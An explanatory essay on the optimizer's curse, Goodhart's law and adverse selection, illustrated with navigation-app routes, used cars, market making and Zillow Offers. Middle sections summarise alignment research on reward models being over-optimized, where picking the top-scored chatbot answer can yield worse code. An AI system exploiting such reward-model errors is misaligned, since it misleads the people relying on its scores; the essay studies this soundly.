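Suppose a trip crosses ten neighbourhoods, with a choice of two streets in each, and every street takes 3 minutes. There are then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible routes, all of which take 30 minutes. The error on a whole route again has a standard deviation of 4 minutes, and it is the sum of independent errors on the ten streets, each with the same standard deviation. The algorithm picks the street with the lower estimate in each neighbourhood, and the total it shows averages 22.9 minutes. If the 1,024 routes shared no streets, the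 lowest estimate would average about 17 minutes. The overlap therefore removes nearly half of the underestimate, but the rest is still larger than the underestimate for ten separate routes.

This example exaggerates the danger, because real detours are seldom all as fast as the main road, but it shows why good accuracy over all the candidates isn't enough. *Joint upper-bound coverage and route-choice utility* (2026), a study of route choice with correlated errors in road speeds, sets an upper bound on the travel time of each path. It tests whether the bounds hold for all the candidate paths at once and, separately, for the path selected. A bound that holds for 90 percent of individual paths could fail much more often for the path an algorithm picks because its bound is low.

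### When only the promise is wrong

In the examples so far, the driver's best choice was the route with the lowest estimate. This is true whenever the estimates are equally reliable and she has the same prior for every route. She should expect the trip to take longer than the app shows, but the same is true of the other routes, and their order doesn't change.

For example, suppose the true times of such routes vary around 30 minutes with a standard deviation of 4, the same as the errors. She should then move each estimate halfway towards 30, an adjustment statisticians call shrinkage. A route estimated at 24 minutes will take 27 on average, and one estimated at 26 will take 28. She should still choose the first route, but allow more than 24 minutes for it.

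The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) explains in *The optimizer's curse* that the optimizer isn't making bad decisions, but that using the estimates behind those decisions to calculate their total value gives a result that is too optimistic.

Gelman and two colleagues had published a paper on the same problem in 2007, without knowing of Smith and Winkler's work. The manuscript of that paper, *Evaluation of multilevel decision trees* (Rogard, Gelman and Lu, 2005), uses the example of two methods for teaching mathematics, each of which works better in some school districts. Officials want to know which method to use in each district, and what the national average score would be if every district used the method that works better there.

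They can answer the first question by testing both methods on a sample of students in each district and picking the one with the higher average. Averaging the winning scores across the country gives too high an answer to the second question, because in districts where the methods are about equally good, the winning score is usually the one that chance has raised. Including more districts doesn't help, because the winning scores are too high on average in all of them. The bias is larger when there are few students per district or their scores vary widely. Rogard and colleagues test two statistical corrections in simulations, and both reduce it.

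The same two problems arise for a commuter, with days in place of districts. Say she has two routes that both take 30 minutes, with independent errors of 4 minutes in each estimate, and each morning she takes whichever looks faster. If we count zero for days when her usual route looks faster, the app shows an average saving of about 2.3 minutes a day. Over 220 commutes, that is more than eight hours. She has saved no time, although none of her choices was a mistake. Anyone who judges an app by adding up the savings it shows will overrate it.

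*Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, separates the bias in the winning option's estimated value from the regret of having picked the wrong option, and finds that the best correction depends on which of them the decision maker cares about. A company that has to justify the cost of introducing a treatment may need an accurate estimate of its value as well as the right choice. Similarly, a driver who only wants the faster route can ignore an error that affects all routes alike, but a driver with a plane to catch also needs an accurate arrival time.

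Gelman thinks Smith and Winkler's paper is better than his own paper with Rogard and makes a stronger case for the problem's importance. He suspects that other researchers have cited his only three times partly because its title is dull. Smith and Winkler consider a single choice among many options that may differ in reliability, while Rogard and colleagues consider repeated choices between two options.

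The result confused one reader of Gelman's post because it seemed to break a basic rule of probability, that the average of the averages for separate cases is the overall average. If each estimate is right on average, it seemed that the chosen ones should be too. The reader's answer was that the choice itself depends on chance because it is based on estimated payoffs.

Estimates can be "right on average" in two senses. In the first, the routes that truly take 24 minutes have estimates that average 24. Statisticians call such estimates unbiased, and the proof assumes them. In the second, the routes that the app estimates at 24 minutes have true times that average 24. In the example above, those true times average 27. Smith and Winkler stress that decision makers know the estimates and not the true values, so they need the average true value for a given estimate.

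A real app would avoid the optimizer's curse if its estimates were right on average for every set of estimates it might produce. A model fitted to many past trips will tend towards this, because it learns what usually happens given similar data. But an app has few past trips to learn from on a chain of residential streets.

### When the choice is wrong

If the app's estimates are much more accurate for one route than another, the route with the lowest estimate may no longer be the best choice. Suppose a freeway always takes 30 minutes and a side-street route always takes 33. The app's estimates for both are right on average, and their errors are normal and independent. The app gets data from many phones on the freeway, so the standard deviation of its error there is only 1 minute, compared with 6 minutes on the side streets.

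The estimated saving from taking the side street is the freeway's estimate minus the side street's. It averages 30 − 33 = −3 minutes, with a standard deviation of √(1² + 6²) = 6.08 minutes. The side street looks faster whenever the estimated saving is above zero, which is 3 / 6.08 = 0.493 standard deviations above the average. If the estimated saving is normally distributed, this happens 31 percent of the time.

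The average claimed saving on those days is the average of a normal variable above a cutoff. That equals the mean plus the standard deviation times *φ*/*p*, where *φ* is the height of the standard bell curve at the cutoff and *p* is the share of cases above it. This gives −3 + 6.08 × 0.353 / 0.311 = 3.9 minutes.

So on nearly a third of days, the app recommends the side street and shows an average saving of 3.9 minutes, but the driver loses 3 minutes by taking it. Over 220 commutes, she would take it about 68 times. The app would show a total saving of about four and a half hours, but she would lose nearly three and a half. She would do better to ignore the app and always take the freeway.

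Most of the error on those days is in the side street's estimate, which averages 26.3 minutes instead of 33. The freeway's estimate averages 30.2. Palko thought the app had reported a freeway slowdown that didn't exist, but in this example it mostly underestimates the side street's travel time.

The next table repeats the calculation with different errors for the side street. The true times and the error for the freeway stay the same.

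| Error for the side street | Days when the app recommends it | Average saving shown on those days | Time lost by taking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.7% | 0.5 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 17% | 1.7 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 6 minutes | 31% | 3.9 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 12 minutes | 40% | 8.6 minutes | 3 minutes |

The side street is equally slow in every row, but when the app has less information about the street, it recommends that route more often and shows a larger time saving.

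The problem grows when several options have unreliable estimates. A commenter under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* imagines ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. The first box is labelled 50, and that estimate is highly reliable. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but someone has set each label by rolling two 20-sided dice and adding the difference between them to the true number. Those labels are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. The first box is the best choice, but five of the others have higher labels, and anyone who picks the highest estimate will take the box marked 60.

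Another commenter there points out that correcting for the curse usually wouldn't change the decision, because the option with the highest estimate usually still ranks first. That seems right when the estimates are similarly reliable. It is less reassuring when choosing between a freeway and a back street, because their estimates can differ greatly in reliability.

The same thing can happen when a program chooses how to make decisions. In *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023) study programs that use past data to find the decision with the lowest expected cost. As with travel times, the chosen decision's cost is underestimated on average when it is estimated from the same data. In one test, a program used 100 observations to divide money among 40 assets, and a setting controlled how strongly it hedged against the data being unrepresentative. Some hedging gave the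 best true results. But with no hedging, the program minimizes the cost measured on past data, so no other setting can look better by that measure, and someone who used it to compare the settings would choose the wrong one.

The freeway example depends on some strong assumptions. The 6-minute error is a guess, and Google's published accuracy figures can't confirm it because they cover only trips that people made. It should include only errors that the freeway doesn't share, since shared errors cancel out when the routes are compared. The example also assumes that errors are normally distributed, which leaves out glitches that can be far larger than a bell curve would predict.

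The least realistic assumption is that the true times never change. A driver who knew that the freeway always took 30 minutes wouldn't need an app. In reality the freeway is sometimes blocked, and then the side street is the better route.

We can allow for this by letting the true saving from the side street vary from day to day. It is now normally distributed, still with a mean of −3 minutes but with a standard deviation of 6 minutes, so the side street is faster on 31 percent of days. With the same errors as before, the app recommends it on 36 percent of days and shows an average saving of 5.8 minutes. The driver actually saves an average of 1.4 minutes on those days, so following the app is now better than always taking the freeway.

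But she can do better still by ignoring small savings. When the app claims a saving of *s* minutes, the true saving averages −3 + (36/73) × (*s* + 3), where 36 is the variance of the true saving and 73 that of the claimed saving. The side street is therefore faster on average only if *s* is more than about 3.1. When the app shows a saving of 2 minutes, the side street is on average half a minute slower than the freeway, and when it shows 10 minutes, the side street is on average 3.4 minutes faster.

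## When a promised gain is too large to believe

If an app's errors follow the same bell curve on every route, the driver saves less time than the app shows, but the true saving still tends to rise with the displayed one. If the data can also have glitches, this holds only up to a certain size. Beyond that, a larger displayed saving mainly makes it more likely that the data are wrong, and the average true saving falls.

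### One wrong segment

Suppose a stretch of road takes 15 minutes to drive, but a fault makes the app record it as 3, while its estimates for all other roads are correct. The app will then send drivers along that road whenever doing so adds less than 12 minutes to their trip compared with the best alternative. An ordinary error of one minute would divert only drivers whose trips the road lengthened by less than a minute.

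The total time lost grows faster than the error. If equal numbers of trips would lose one minute, two minutes and so on by using the road, the 12-minute error diverts 12 times as many trips as the one-minute error. Those trips lose an average of 6 minutes each instead of 30 seconds, so the total loss is 144 times as large.

The size of the claimed saving also misleads the drivers affected, because those who lose the most see the smallest and so most believable claims. A driver for whom the road is 11 minutes slower sees a claimed saving of 1 minute, while a driver for whom it is 2 minutes slower sees a claimed saving of 10 minutes.

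In the earlier example of a 200-segment route, ordinary errors partly cancelled and left a typical total error of about 42 seconds. A 12-minute glitch is about 17 times that, so the errors on the other segments are very unlikely to offset it.

Route search is good at finding a segment like this because one segment belongs to many routes. In the earlier example of ten neighbourhoods, every street is on 512 of the 1,024 possible routes. A road whose estimated travel time is 12 minutes too low therefore attracts trips from a wide area.

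An error in the other direction usually wastes less time. If the app records the road as taking 27 minutes, drivers who should have used it take their next-best route, which in a dense street grid may be only a minute or two slower. The exceptions are roads with no good substitute, such as the A9 in Scotland.

### The chance of a glitch

To judge a claimed saving, we need to know how often glitches produce a claim of that size and how often everything else does. As an invented example, suppose the claimed savings of ordinary candidates are normally distributed with a mean of −5 minutes, because most detours are slower than the usual route, and a variance of 20. The other 1 percent of candidates have a glitch, which produces any claimed saving from 0 to 30 minutes with equal probability.

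If *f*(*s*) is the height of the ordinary bell curve at a claimed saving of *s* minutes, Bayes' rule gives

P(glitch | *s*) = (0.01 / 30) / (0.01 / 30 + 0.99 × *f*(*s*)).

At 10 minutes, glitches contribute 0.000333 and ordinary candidates 0.000319, so the chance of a glitch is 51 percent.

The average true saving depends on how much of the variance is signal. Suppose real differences between routes account for 16 of the 20 and ordinary noise accounts for the other 4. An ordinary candidate then truly saves −5 + 0.8 × (*s* + 5) minutes on average. A candidate with a glitch is otherwise a typical detour, so it loses 5 minutes on average, whatever saving the app shows.

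| Claimed saving | Chance of a glitch | Average true saving |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 2% | 1.3 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 4% | 2.6 minutes |
| 7 minutes | 12% | 3.4 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 51% | 0.9 minutes |
| 12 minutes | 84% | 2.8 minutes lost |
| 15 minutes | 99% | 4.8 minutes lost |

Offers of about 7 minutes are the best. A driver who knew these figures would accept promised gains between roughly 1.3 and 10.4 minutes and refuse the rest. The change is abrupt because a bell curve falls steeply. Among ordinary candidates, a promised gain of 15 minutes is about 80 times rarer than one of 10, while among glitches the two are equally common.

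Glitches make up 1 percent of all candidates, but 7 percent of those that look faster than the usual route and 94 percent of those that appear to save more than 10 minutes. An app could therefore be very accurate overall even though nearly all the largest savings it predicted were false.

The result doesn't depend much on how common glitches are. If they affected one candidate in 1,000 instead of one in 100, the promised saving above which a glitch is the more likely explanation would rise only from just under 10 minutes to just under 13. The result depends far more on the assumption that real savings follow a bell curve.

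### When large savings are real

Under that assumption, an ordinary candidate's estimated saving exceeds 15 minutes about four times in a million. Large savings are more common in real traffic, because a crash can block a freeway for an hour. Suppose there is also a 2 percent chance of a real jam on the usual road, and that the app correctly measures the savings from avoiding it. Suppose too that these savings are spread evenly from 0 to 30 minutes, like the false savings from glitches.

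| Claimed saving | Chance of a glitch | Chance of a real jam | Average true saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 2% | 4% | 1.3 minutes |
| 7 minutes | 10% | 20% | 4.1 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 25% | 51% | 5.5 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 33% | 66% | 8.3 minutes |

When the app claims a saving of 15 minutes, the chance of a glitch falls from 99 percent to about a third. The driver should still take the detour, because she gains 15 minutes if the saving is real and loses only 5 on average if it isn't. She should refuse a claimed saving of this size only if the chance of a glitch is above 75 percent.

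This depends on how much time a driver loses to a glitch. If the false shortcut led to a closed road and added 30 minutes on average, the expected gain would disappear.

So a driver can't judge a claim by its size alone. When ordinary differences between routes can't explain a claimed saving, the chance that it is real depends on whether large real savings or large errors are more common. The same claim is therefore more believable on a freeway with frequent crashes than on a quiet rural road. A claim is certain to be false only if it exceeds the whole remaining travel time, as those PiunikaWeb relayed did.

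Independent evidence of a cause can change the odds a great deal. Suppose drivers see clear road ahead in 90 percent of glitches but only 10 percent of real jams. The odds at 15 minutes were two to one in favour of a jam. A clear view changes them to 0.2 to 0.9, so the chance of a glitch rises to 82 percent and the detour loses 1.4 minutes on average. Suppose instead that the driver hears a crash report on the radio, which happens in half of real jams and 1 percent of glitches. The chance of a glitch drops to about 1 percent.

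Evidence that a large promised gain is real has to come from a source other than the data behind the estimate. A red line on the app's map isn't independent evidence, because the app draws it from the same speed readings.

A small claim doesn't show that a route is safe, either. A test based on size would have missed the collapsed bridge in Hickory.

### Goodhart's law

Economists and computer scientists study this problem as Goodhart's law. In 1975, Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

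Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen. The driving examples in the table are not theirs.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example from driving |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high measurement also selects for noise | A side street ranks first because its estimate is a few minutes too low |
| Extremal | At extreme values, the usual relationship between measurement and goal no longer holds | A 15-minute road appears to take 3 minutes |
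| Causal | Acting on the measurement changes the relationship | Drivers crowd onto a shortcut |
| Adversarial | Someone with different goals exploits the measurement | A resident uses phones to make her street look slow |

Their example of the extremal variant is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Someone who has used the gauge only on ordinary days may have correctly learned how its readings relate to wind damage, but that relationship fails in a storm.

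*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a blog post, objects that the regressional variant doesn't seem to be what the original law was about, and that including it makes the term very broad. This complaint about the name is reasonable, because a driver who picks the lowest estimate doesn't cause any regularity to collapse. The estimates are just as accurate as they were before she chose.

The distinction between regressional and extremal errors is more useful. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of decision-making agents, calls regressional errors the easiest to beat and advises readers to "just use Bayes". It says extremal errors are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply. The glitch example has features of both. We could solve it with Bayes' rule only because we had assumed how often glitches occur and how large a saving the app shows when they do. Someone who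 fitted a bell curve to ordinary trips would have expected to save 11 minutes when the app promised 15.

### Light and heavy tails

The sharp change comes from the tail of the error distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) defines a distribution as heavy-tailed if the chance that a draw *N* exceeds *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as *x* grows, meaning that e^(*tx*) × P(*N* > *x*) goes to infinity for every positive *t*. A bell curve does not meet this definition, so it is light-tailed.

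The paper is about language models, the programs behind chatbots, but two of its theorems apply to any choice based on a score that is the sum of a true value and an error. Here, the claimed saving *S* is the true saving *T* plus the noise *N*, and the app accepts only candidates with *S* above some threshold.

The theorem on heavy tails has four conditions:

- *T* and *N* are independent.
- *T* has a finite average.
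- *N* is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. When the sum of two such errors is very large, one of them is usually responsible for nearly all of it.
- Large values of *T* are much rarer than large values of *N*. The ratio of their tail probabilities must shrink faster than 1/*t* as the threshold *t* rises.

The average true value of the accepted candidates then returns to the average of all candidates as the threshold rises, so extremely strict selection does no better than choosing at random.

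The theorem on light tails also requires independence. The error's tail must be so light that the chance of exceeding *t* + 1, divided by the chance of exceeding *t*, approaches zero as *t* grows. If these conditions hold and *T* has a finite average and no upper limit, the average of *T* among the accepted candidates grows without limit as the threshold rises.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a blog post about the same result, explains the difference in terms of the most likely combination of value and error behind a high score. Under a bell curve, each further step above the mean is much rarer than the last. Of all values at least 4 standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1 percent are at least 5 above it. A high score therefore most likely comes partly from value and partly from error. In the example above, an ordinary candidate estimated to save 15 minutes scores 20 minutes better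 than average, of which about 16 are real and 4 are error.

With heavy tails, one very large value is more likely than two fairly large ones, so a large claimed saving is either almost entirely real or almost entirely error. When we added real jams, a claimed saving of 15 minutes was hardly ever a mixture of the two. If true savings have the heavier tail, stricter selection mostly finds real savings.

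The theorems don't fit driving exactly, because no detour can save more time than the whole trip takes. In a footnote about a similar difficulty, Kwa and colleagues treat a bounded quantity as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range.

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) study how the true value of the top-scoring candidate changes as the number of candidates grows, in the bounded case and with errors that are independent of the true value. With normal errors, the true value keeps rising towards the maximum. With errors from a Laplace distribution, whose tails shrink exponentially, it levels off below the maximum. With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually returns to the average of all candidates.

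That return can require many candidates before it shows. Gui and colleagues prove that a defect confined to the top 1 percent of scores has little effect until there are around 100 candidates. Similarly, if each candidate independently has a 1 percent chance of a glitch, the chance of at least one glitch is 10 percent with ten candidates and 63 percent with 100. A test that compares ten routes at a time could miss a problem that dominates when the app searches thousands.

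Heavier tails also make the largest error grow faster as the number of candidates increases. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for a family of distributions in which the largest of *n* errors grows roughly as (log *n*)^(1/*θ*), where a smaller *θ* means a heavier tail. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 triples log *n*, which multiplies the largest error by about 1.7 if *θ* is 2, as for a bell curve, and by about 9 if *θ* is ½.

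In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) give rough limits on how selective one can safely be, based on the correlation between the measurement and the goal. They suggest that with thick-tailed errors and a correlation of 0.99, selecting fewer than the top 14 percent can be counterproductive. Safely selecting the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995. With normal errors and a correlation of 0.99, their formula implies that selection can be stricter than one candidate in a billion before the measurement loses most of its value as a guide. These are rules of thumb from a simple model, but they show that a high overall correlation doesn't guarantee that it is safe to select only the top few candidates.

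This also answers an objection in the comments on *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment*, another blog post. A commenter argues that people who optimize will be disappointed because of the optimizer's curse but will still do better on average than people who don't, given fairly weak assumptions about the errors, though the commenter isn't sure what those assumptions are. Independence is enough to guarantee that selecting for high scores does no worse than picking a candidate at random. But a driver who turns down a detour takes her usual route, which in the example is 5 minutes faster than the average detour, so a method that picks detours no better than chance adds an average of 5 minutes to her trip.

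### When errors depend on the route

All these guarantees assume that large errors are equally likely on good and bad options. A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* calls this implausible, because a measurement that works in ordinary situations can be unrelated or even opposed to the goal in other situations. Navigation apps have the same problem because they have less data on side streets, which are usually slower than the freeway.

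Kwa and colleagues show with an example that light tails and unbiased estimates aren't enough in such cases. True values follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Middling options, with true values between −1 and 1, have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and the app measures all other options perfectly. To score 10, a perfectly measured option would have to be 10 standard deviations above average, while a middling option needs an error of only about 5 standard deviations. Nearly all extreme scores therefore belong to middling options. Kwa and colleagues say the average true value of the selected options approaches 0 as selection gets stricter, but it should approach 1, because the best middling options need the smallest errors. In either case, stricter selection stops finding better options.

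Choosing the option with the best estimate can also be worse than choosing at random. Gui and colleagues prove that this eventually happens if errors are normally distributed and vary most among the worst options. A driver faces this situation when the app has the least data on the slowest streets.

Heavy tails can make dependence even more harmful. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) construct a case in which large errors occur mainly where the true value is low. As selection becomes stricter, the true value falls to its minimum, though it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. They also find that when the goal and the error are normally distributed and correlated with each other, selecting for the measurement keeps improving the goal if the goal varies more than the error.

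### How common heavy-tailed errors are

Google's published accuracy figures don't show whether errors in predicted travel times have heavy tails. A root-mean-square error of 138 seconds could come from many errors of about that size or from many small errors and a few enormous ones. False closures and missing bridges show that enormous errors exist, but not how often they occur among the routes an app considers.

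Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two reward models, which are programs that score a chatbot's answers as a substitute for human judgement. One model's scores for 16,000 chatbot-written texts looked approximately normal. Its scores for 30,000 random strings were harder to interpret and included one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. They conclude that the errors are probably light-tailed, but warn that errors and true quality are unlikely to be independent.

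Gui and colleagues tested what happens when a program picks, from up to 32 answers, the one a reward model scores highest. They tried 13 reward models on five kinds of task, for a total of 65 cases. In six cases, all involving writing computer code, the top-scoring eighth of answers were worse than the average answer. With one of these models, the share of correct answers was highest when it chose between two answers and about 6 percentage points lower when it chose among 32. In three other cases, choosing by score was harmful from the start.

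These failures were therefore rare but concentrated in one type of task. The models' average accuracy at ranking answers predicted the failures almost as well as a test of their highest scores did, which is somewhat reassuring for anyone who has only average accuracy figures. But the researchers could check every answer, including those the models would have rejected, whereas a navigation company can't check routes that nobody drives.

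## When someone else knows more: adverse selection in markets

Economists developed the idea of adverse selection for deals in which the better-informed side profits from the other's mistakes. When a navigation app misjudges a side street, by contrast, nobody has planned the mistake or profits from it.

### Used cars

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) is about used cars. The owner knows how good her car is, but the buyer can't tell until he has paid. In Akerlof's numerical example, converted here into dollars, cars are worth between $0 and $20,000 to their owners, with every value equally common. Each car is worth one and a half times as much to buyers as to its owner, so every car ought to be sold.

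Suppose a buyer offers $15,000, which is what the average car is worth to him. Owners who value their cars at more than that refuse. The remaining cars are worth an average of $7,500 to their owners and $11,250 to him, so he loses an average of $3,750 on each purchase, even though he estimated the value of the average car correctly.

Lowering the offer doesn't help. If he offers $11,250, the owners of the best remaining cars drop out too, and the average car he can get is worth about $8,440 to him. Whatever he offers, the average car he can get is worth only three quarters of that to him, so the market disappears. It would survive only if buyers valued the cars at least twice as highly as their owners did.

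### A trade as evidence

Glosten and Milgrom (1985) applied similar reasoning to market makers, who offer to buy and to sell the same stock at all times. Ricki Heicklen, a former trader who now teaches trading, gives the example of a company that is rumoured to be merging. Its stock will be worth $100 if the merger happens and nothing if it doesn't. In the past, 80 percent of such rumours have proved true, so a market maker values the stock at $80 and offers to buy it at $79 or sell it at $81. If other people traded at random, the market maker would make a dollar per trade on average.

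But someone who buys at $81 probably thinks the stock is worth more than that. He may have read the company's documents, or looked at a different set of past mergers and found that 85 percent went through. His purchase is evidence that $80 was too low, but the market maker gets it only after she has sold.

Suppose that 90 of every 100 traders buy or sell at random and the other 10 know whether the merger will happen. She earns $90 from the 90 random traders. Averaged over many such rumours, eight of the ten informed traders buy stock worth $100 for $81, and two sell her worthless stock for $79. She loses 8 × 19 + 2 × 79 = $310 to them. Her net loss is $220, or $2.20 per trade, even though her estimate of $80 is right on average.

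If the merger is going to happen, a trader buys with probability 0.55 (all of the informed 10 percent and half of the other 90). If it isn't, the probability is 0.45. Bayes' rule gives

P(merger | purchase) = (0.8 × 0.55) / (0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.45) = 0.83.

The stock is therefore worth about $83 after a purchase and, by the same calculation, about $76.60 after a sale. To break even, she has to quote those two prices before the trade. This is how Glosten and Milgrom explained why market makers buy and sell at different prices even when they have no costs and make no profit. If she quotes $79 and $81, she avoids losing money only if no more than about 3 percent of traders are informed.

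Heicklen advises traders to place only orders they would still want after learning that someone had accepted them. Traders who follow this advice can still trade against the crowd. One of her readers gave the example of the investor Michael Burry, from Michael Lewis's *The Big Short*. Burry kept buying shares in the software company Avant! as the price fell from $12 to $2, and a few months later another company bought it for $22 a share. The sellers' eagerness was evidence against buying, but Burry had studied the company closely and had better evidence.

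### Stale quotes

A quote can also be wrong because it is old. Bishop, in *The Evolution of the Crumbling Quote Signal*, explains how this happens on American stock exchanges. A buyer leaves an order on one exchange to buy a stock at the midpoint between the highest buying price and the lowest selling price anywhere in the market. If those prices are $10.00 and $10.02, the order stands at $10.01. A seller on another exchange then fills all the orders to buy at $10.00, so the highest buying price falls to $9.99 and the midpoint to $10.005. Until this news reaches the first exchange, the order still stands at $10.01, and a trader with a faster connection can sell to the buyer at half a cent above the new midpoint.

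A stale quote, like an old traffic reading, was right when it was made. But other traders look for stale quotes and trade only on those that are wrong in their favour.

Informed traders also adapt. IEX, the exchange Bishop writes about, began delaying incoming orders by 350 microseconds, slightly longer than the 300 or so it normally needed to learn of a price change elsewhere. This stopped traders from reacting to a change before IEX did, but the exchange came to suspect that they were predicting changes a millisecond or two ahead, so it began making its own predictions to protect waiting orders. In a test on one day's data, its first rule gave about 570,000 correct warnings and 860,000 false ones. Bishop considers this acceptable because each false warning lasts only 10 milliseconds, which adds up to about one second per stock over the day.

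### Orders that fail when they would have paid

The trader accepting a quote can also be the one with old information. Albers, Cucuringu and colleagues (2025), in *The good, the bad, and latency*, tested this at Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. In one week of April 2023, they sent 3.1 million Bitcoin orders of one dollar each, at a total cost of about $990. They always paired a buy order with a sell order, so they weren't betting on which way the price would move. They then recorded whether each order got the price displayed when they sent it, and how the price moved afterwards, usually over the next second or two.

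An order counts as failed if the price got worse before the order arrived. Only 1.35 percent of the orders failed, but most of those would have made money. The table gives failure rates from formulas fitted to the results, including those of two later experiments. A basis point is a hundredth of a percent.

| Market | Orders | Failure rate if the order would not have gained | Failure rate if it would have gained 2 basis points |
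|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin on Bybit | 3.1 million | 0.09% | 8.6% |
| Ethereum on Bybit | 1.1 million | 1.4% | 8.3% |
| Bitcoin on Binance | 41,000 | 0.04% | 31% |

Some of this pattern is mechanical, as Albers and colleagues acknowledge. A buy order fails when the price rises before the order arrives, and prices seldom fall back within a second or two. Most failed orders would therefore have been profitable even if nobody had special information.

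Competition for good deals would produce the same pattern. In a simple model, the price jumps on a larger exchange and everyone sees it. A market maker tries to cancel her old quote while our trader and *n* rivals try to accept it, and their messages arrive in random order. Our trader gets the quote only if his message arrives first, which happens with probability 1/(*n* + 2), or 50 percent with no rivals and 10 percent with eight. When a quote is a bad deal, nobody competes for it and he gets it almost every time.

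The team also looked at the orders that one common strategy would have sent, buying on Bybit just after the price rose on Binance and selling just after it fell. At the displayed prices, the strategy should have gained an average of 3.689 basis points between one trade and the next, but it gained 0.003. I would treat the size of that drop with caution, because there were only 381 completed trades and their results varied by nearly 29 basis points. A steadier measure, the average gain shortly after each trade, fell by about 30 percent, from 2.09 to 1.46 basis points. Neither figure would have covered Bybit's fee of 3 basis points.

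### The winner's curse

A buyer can also overpay when nobody knows more than he does. In another of Heicklen's examples, a man at a town fair thinks a wheelbarrow is worth about $200. He bids $180 and beats rivals who bid between $25 and $175, then finds that shops sell it for $120. If he had valued it at $120 and bid $108, someone else would have won and he would have neither gained nor lost money.

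Suppose ten people independently estimate the value of a wheelbarrow worth $120, and their estimates are right on average with a standard deviation of $20. The highest estimate averages about $151, for the same reason that the lowest of ten route estimates tends to be too low. If everyone bids 10 percent less than their estimate, the winner pays about $136 and loses $16 on average. With only two bidders, the highest estimate averages $131, and the winner makes about $2 with the same 10 percent discount. Bidders therefore need to reduce their bids more when they have more rivals.

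The seller in this example doesn't need to know what the wheelbarrow is worth, and the losing bidders are as uncertain as the winner. Their lower bids are still evidence that the winner overestimated, but he sees them too late. The optimizer's curse is the same effect, except that one person estimates many options instead of many people estimating one.

### Zillow Offers

Companies called iBuyers use automated valuations to make cash offers for homes within hours, then resell the homes. Zillow, which runs a large property website, entered this business with Zillow Offers. In a letter to shareholders quoted by WRAL TechWire, the company said it had hoped to be "a market maker, not a market risk taker".

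On November 2, 2021, Zillow (2021) announced that it was closing Zillow Offers. It had written down the value of its homes by about $304 million in the third quarter because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for, and it expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter. The division that included Zillow Offers lost $422 million before tax in the third quarter. Zillow bought 9,680 homes that quarter and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021), so the write-down came to about $31,000 per home bought.

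Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the difficulty of forecasting home prices for the failure of its home buying business. The announcement didn't mention the possibility that owners had mostly accepted the offers that were too high. The company said elsewhere that it had always offered sellers a fair market price, according to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*. But in Akerlof's example, the buyer loses money by offering a price that is fair on average.

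An invented example shows how forecast errors differ from selection by sellers. Suppose 100 homes look identical to a company's algorithm, which values each at $300,000. Half are worth $285,000, because of a damp basement or a noisy neighbour, and half are worth $315,000. The owners know which is which. The company offers $289,200 for each home, 3.6 percent below its estimate.

If owners accepted at random, the company would make $10,800 per home on average. Instead, all 50 owners of the worse homes accept, along with 5 owners of better homes who need to sell quickly. These 55 homes are worth about $287,700 on average, so the company loses about $1,500 on each.

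Now suppose that the homes really are identical and worth $300,000, but that all prices fall by 5 percent before the company can resell. It then loses $4,200 per home, but not because of selection. In both cases, the company's accounts would show homes bought for more than they later sold for. To tell the cases apart, we would need to know what the homes whose owners refused the offer later sold for. Those homes would also sell for less than the algorithm's valuation after a general fall in prices, but for more than the valuation if sellers had exploited what they knew.

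No such comparison is available for Zillow, but there is evidence about iBuyers in general. In *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020) found that iBuyers paid 3.6 percentage points less than other buyers for similar homes. They avoided the quarter of homes that were hardest to price from recorded characteristics and earned their lowest returns on homes that were difficult to price. The researchers attribute this to things an algorithm can't easily capture, such as the view or the state of the house next door, which the owner probably knows about. In *iBuyer vs Agent*, Zhang, Lu and Gui add that iBuyers rely partly on what sellers report about their own homes.

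In a model that Buchak and colleagues fitted to the data, iBuyers' market share falls from about 5 percent to just above 1 percent if they can't tell good homes from bad ones. One of the researchers, writing for Columbia Business School, says that a valuation error of just above 5 percent can attract problem homes to iBuyers and make their market share collapse.

Low returns on hard-to-price homes are weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than they seem, because the winner's curse would produce them too. Even if owners know nothing special about their homes and take the highest of several offers, the company that overestimates a home's value most will win, and it will overpay by more when homes are harder to price.

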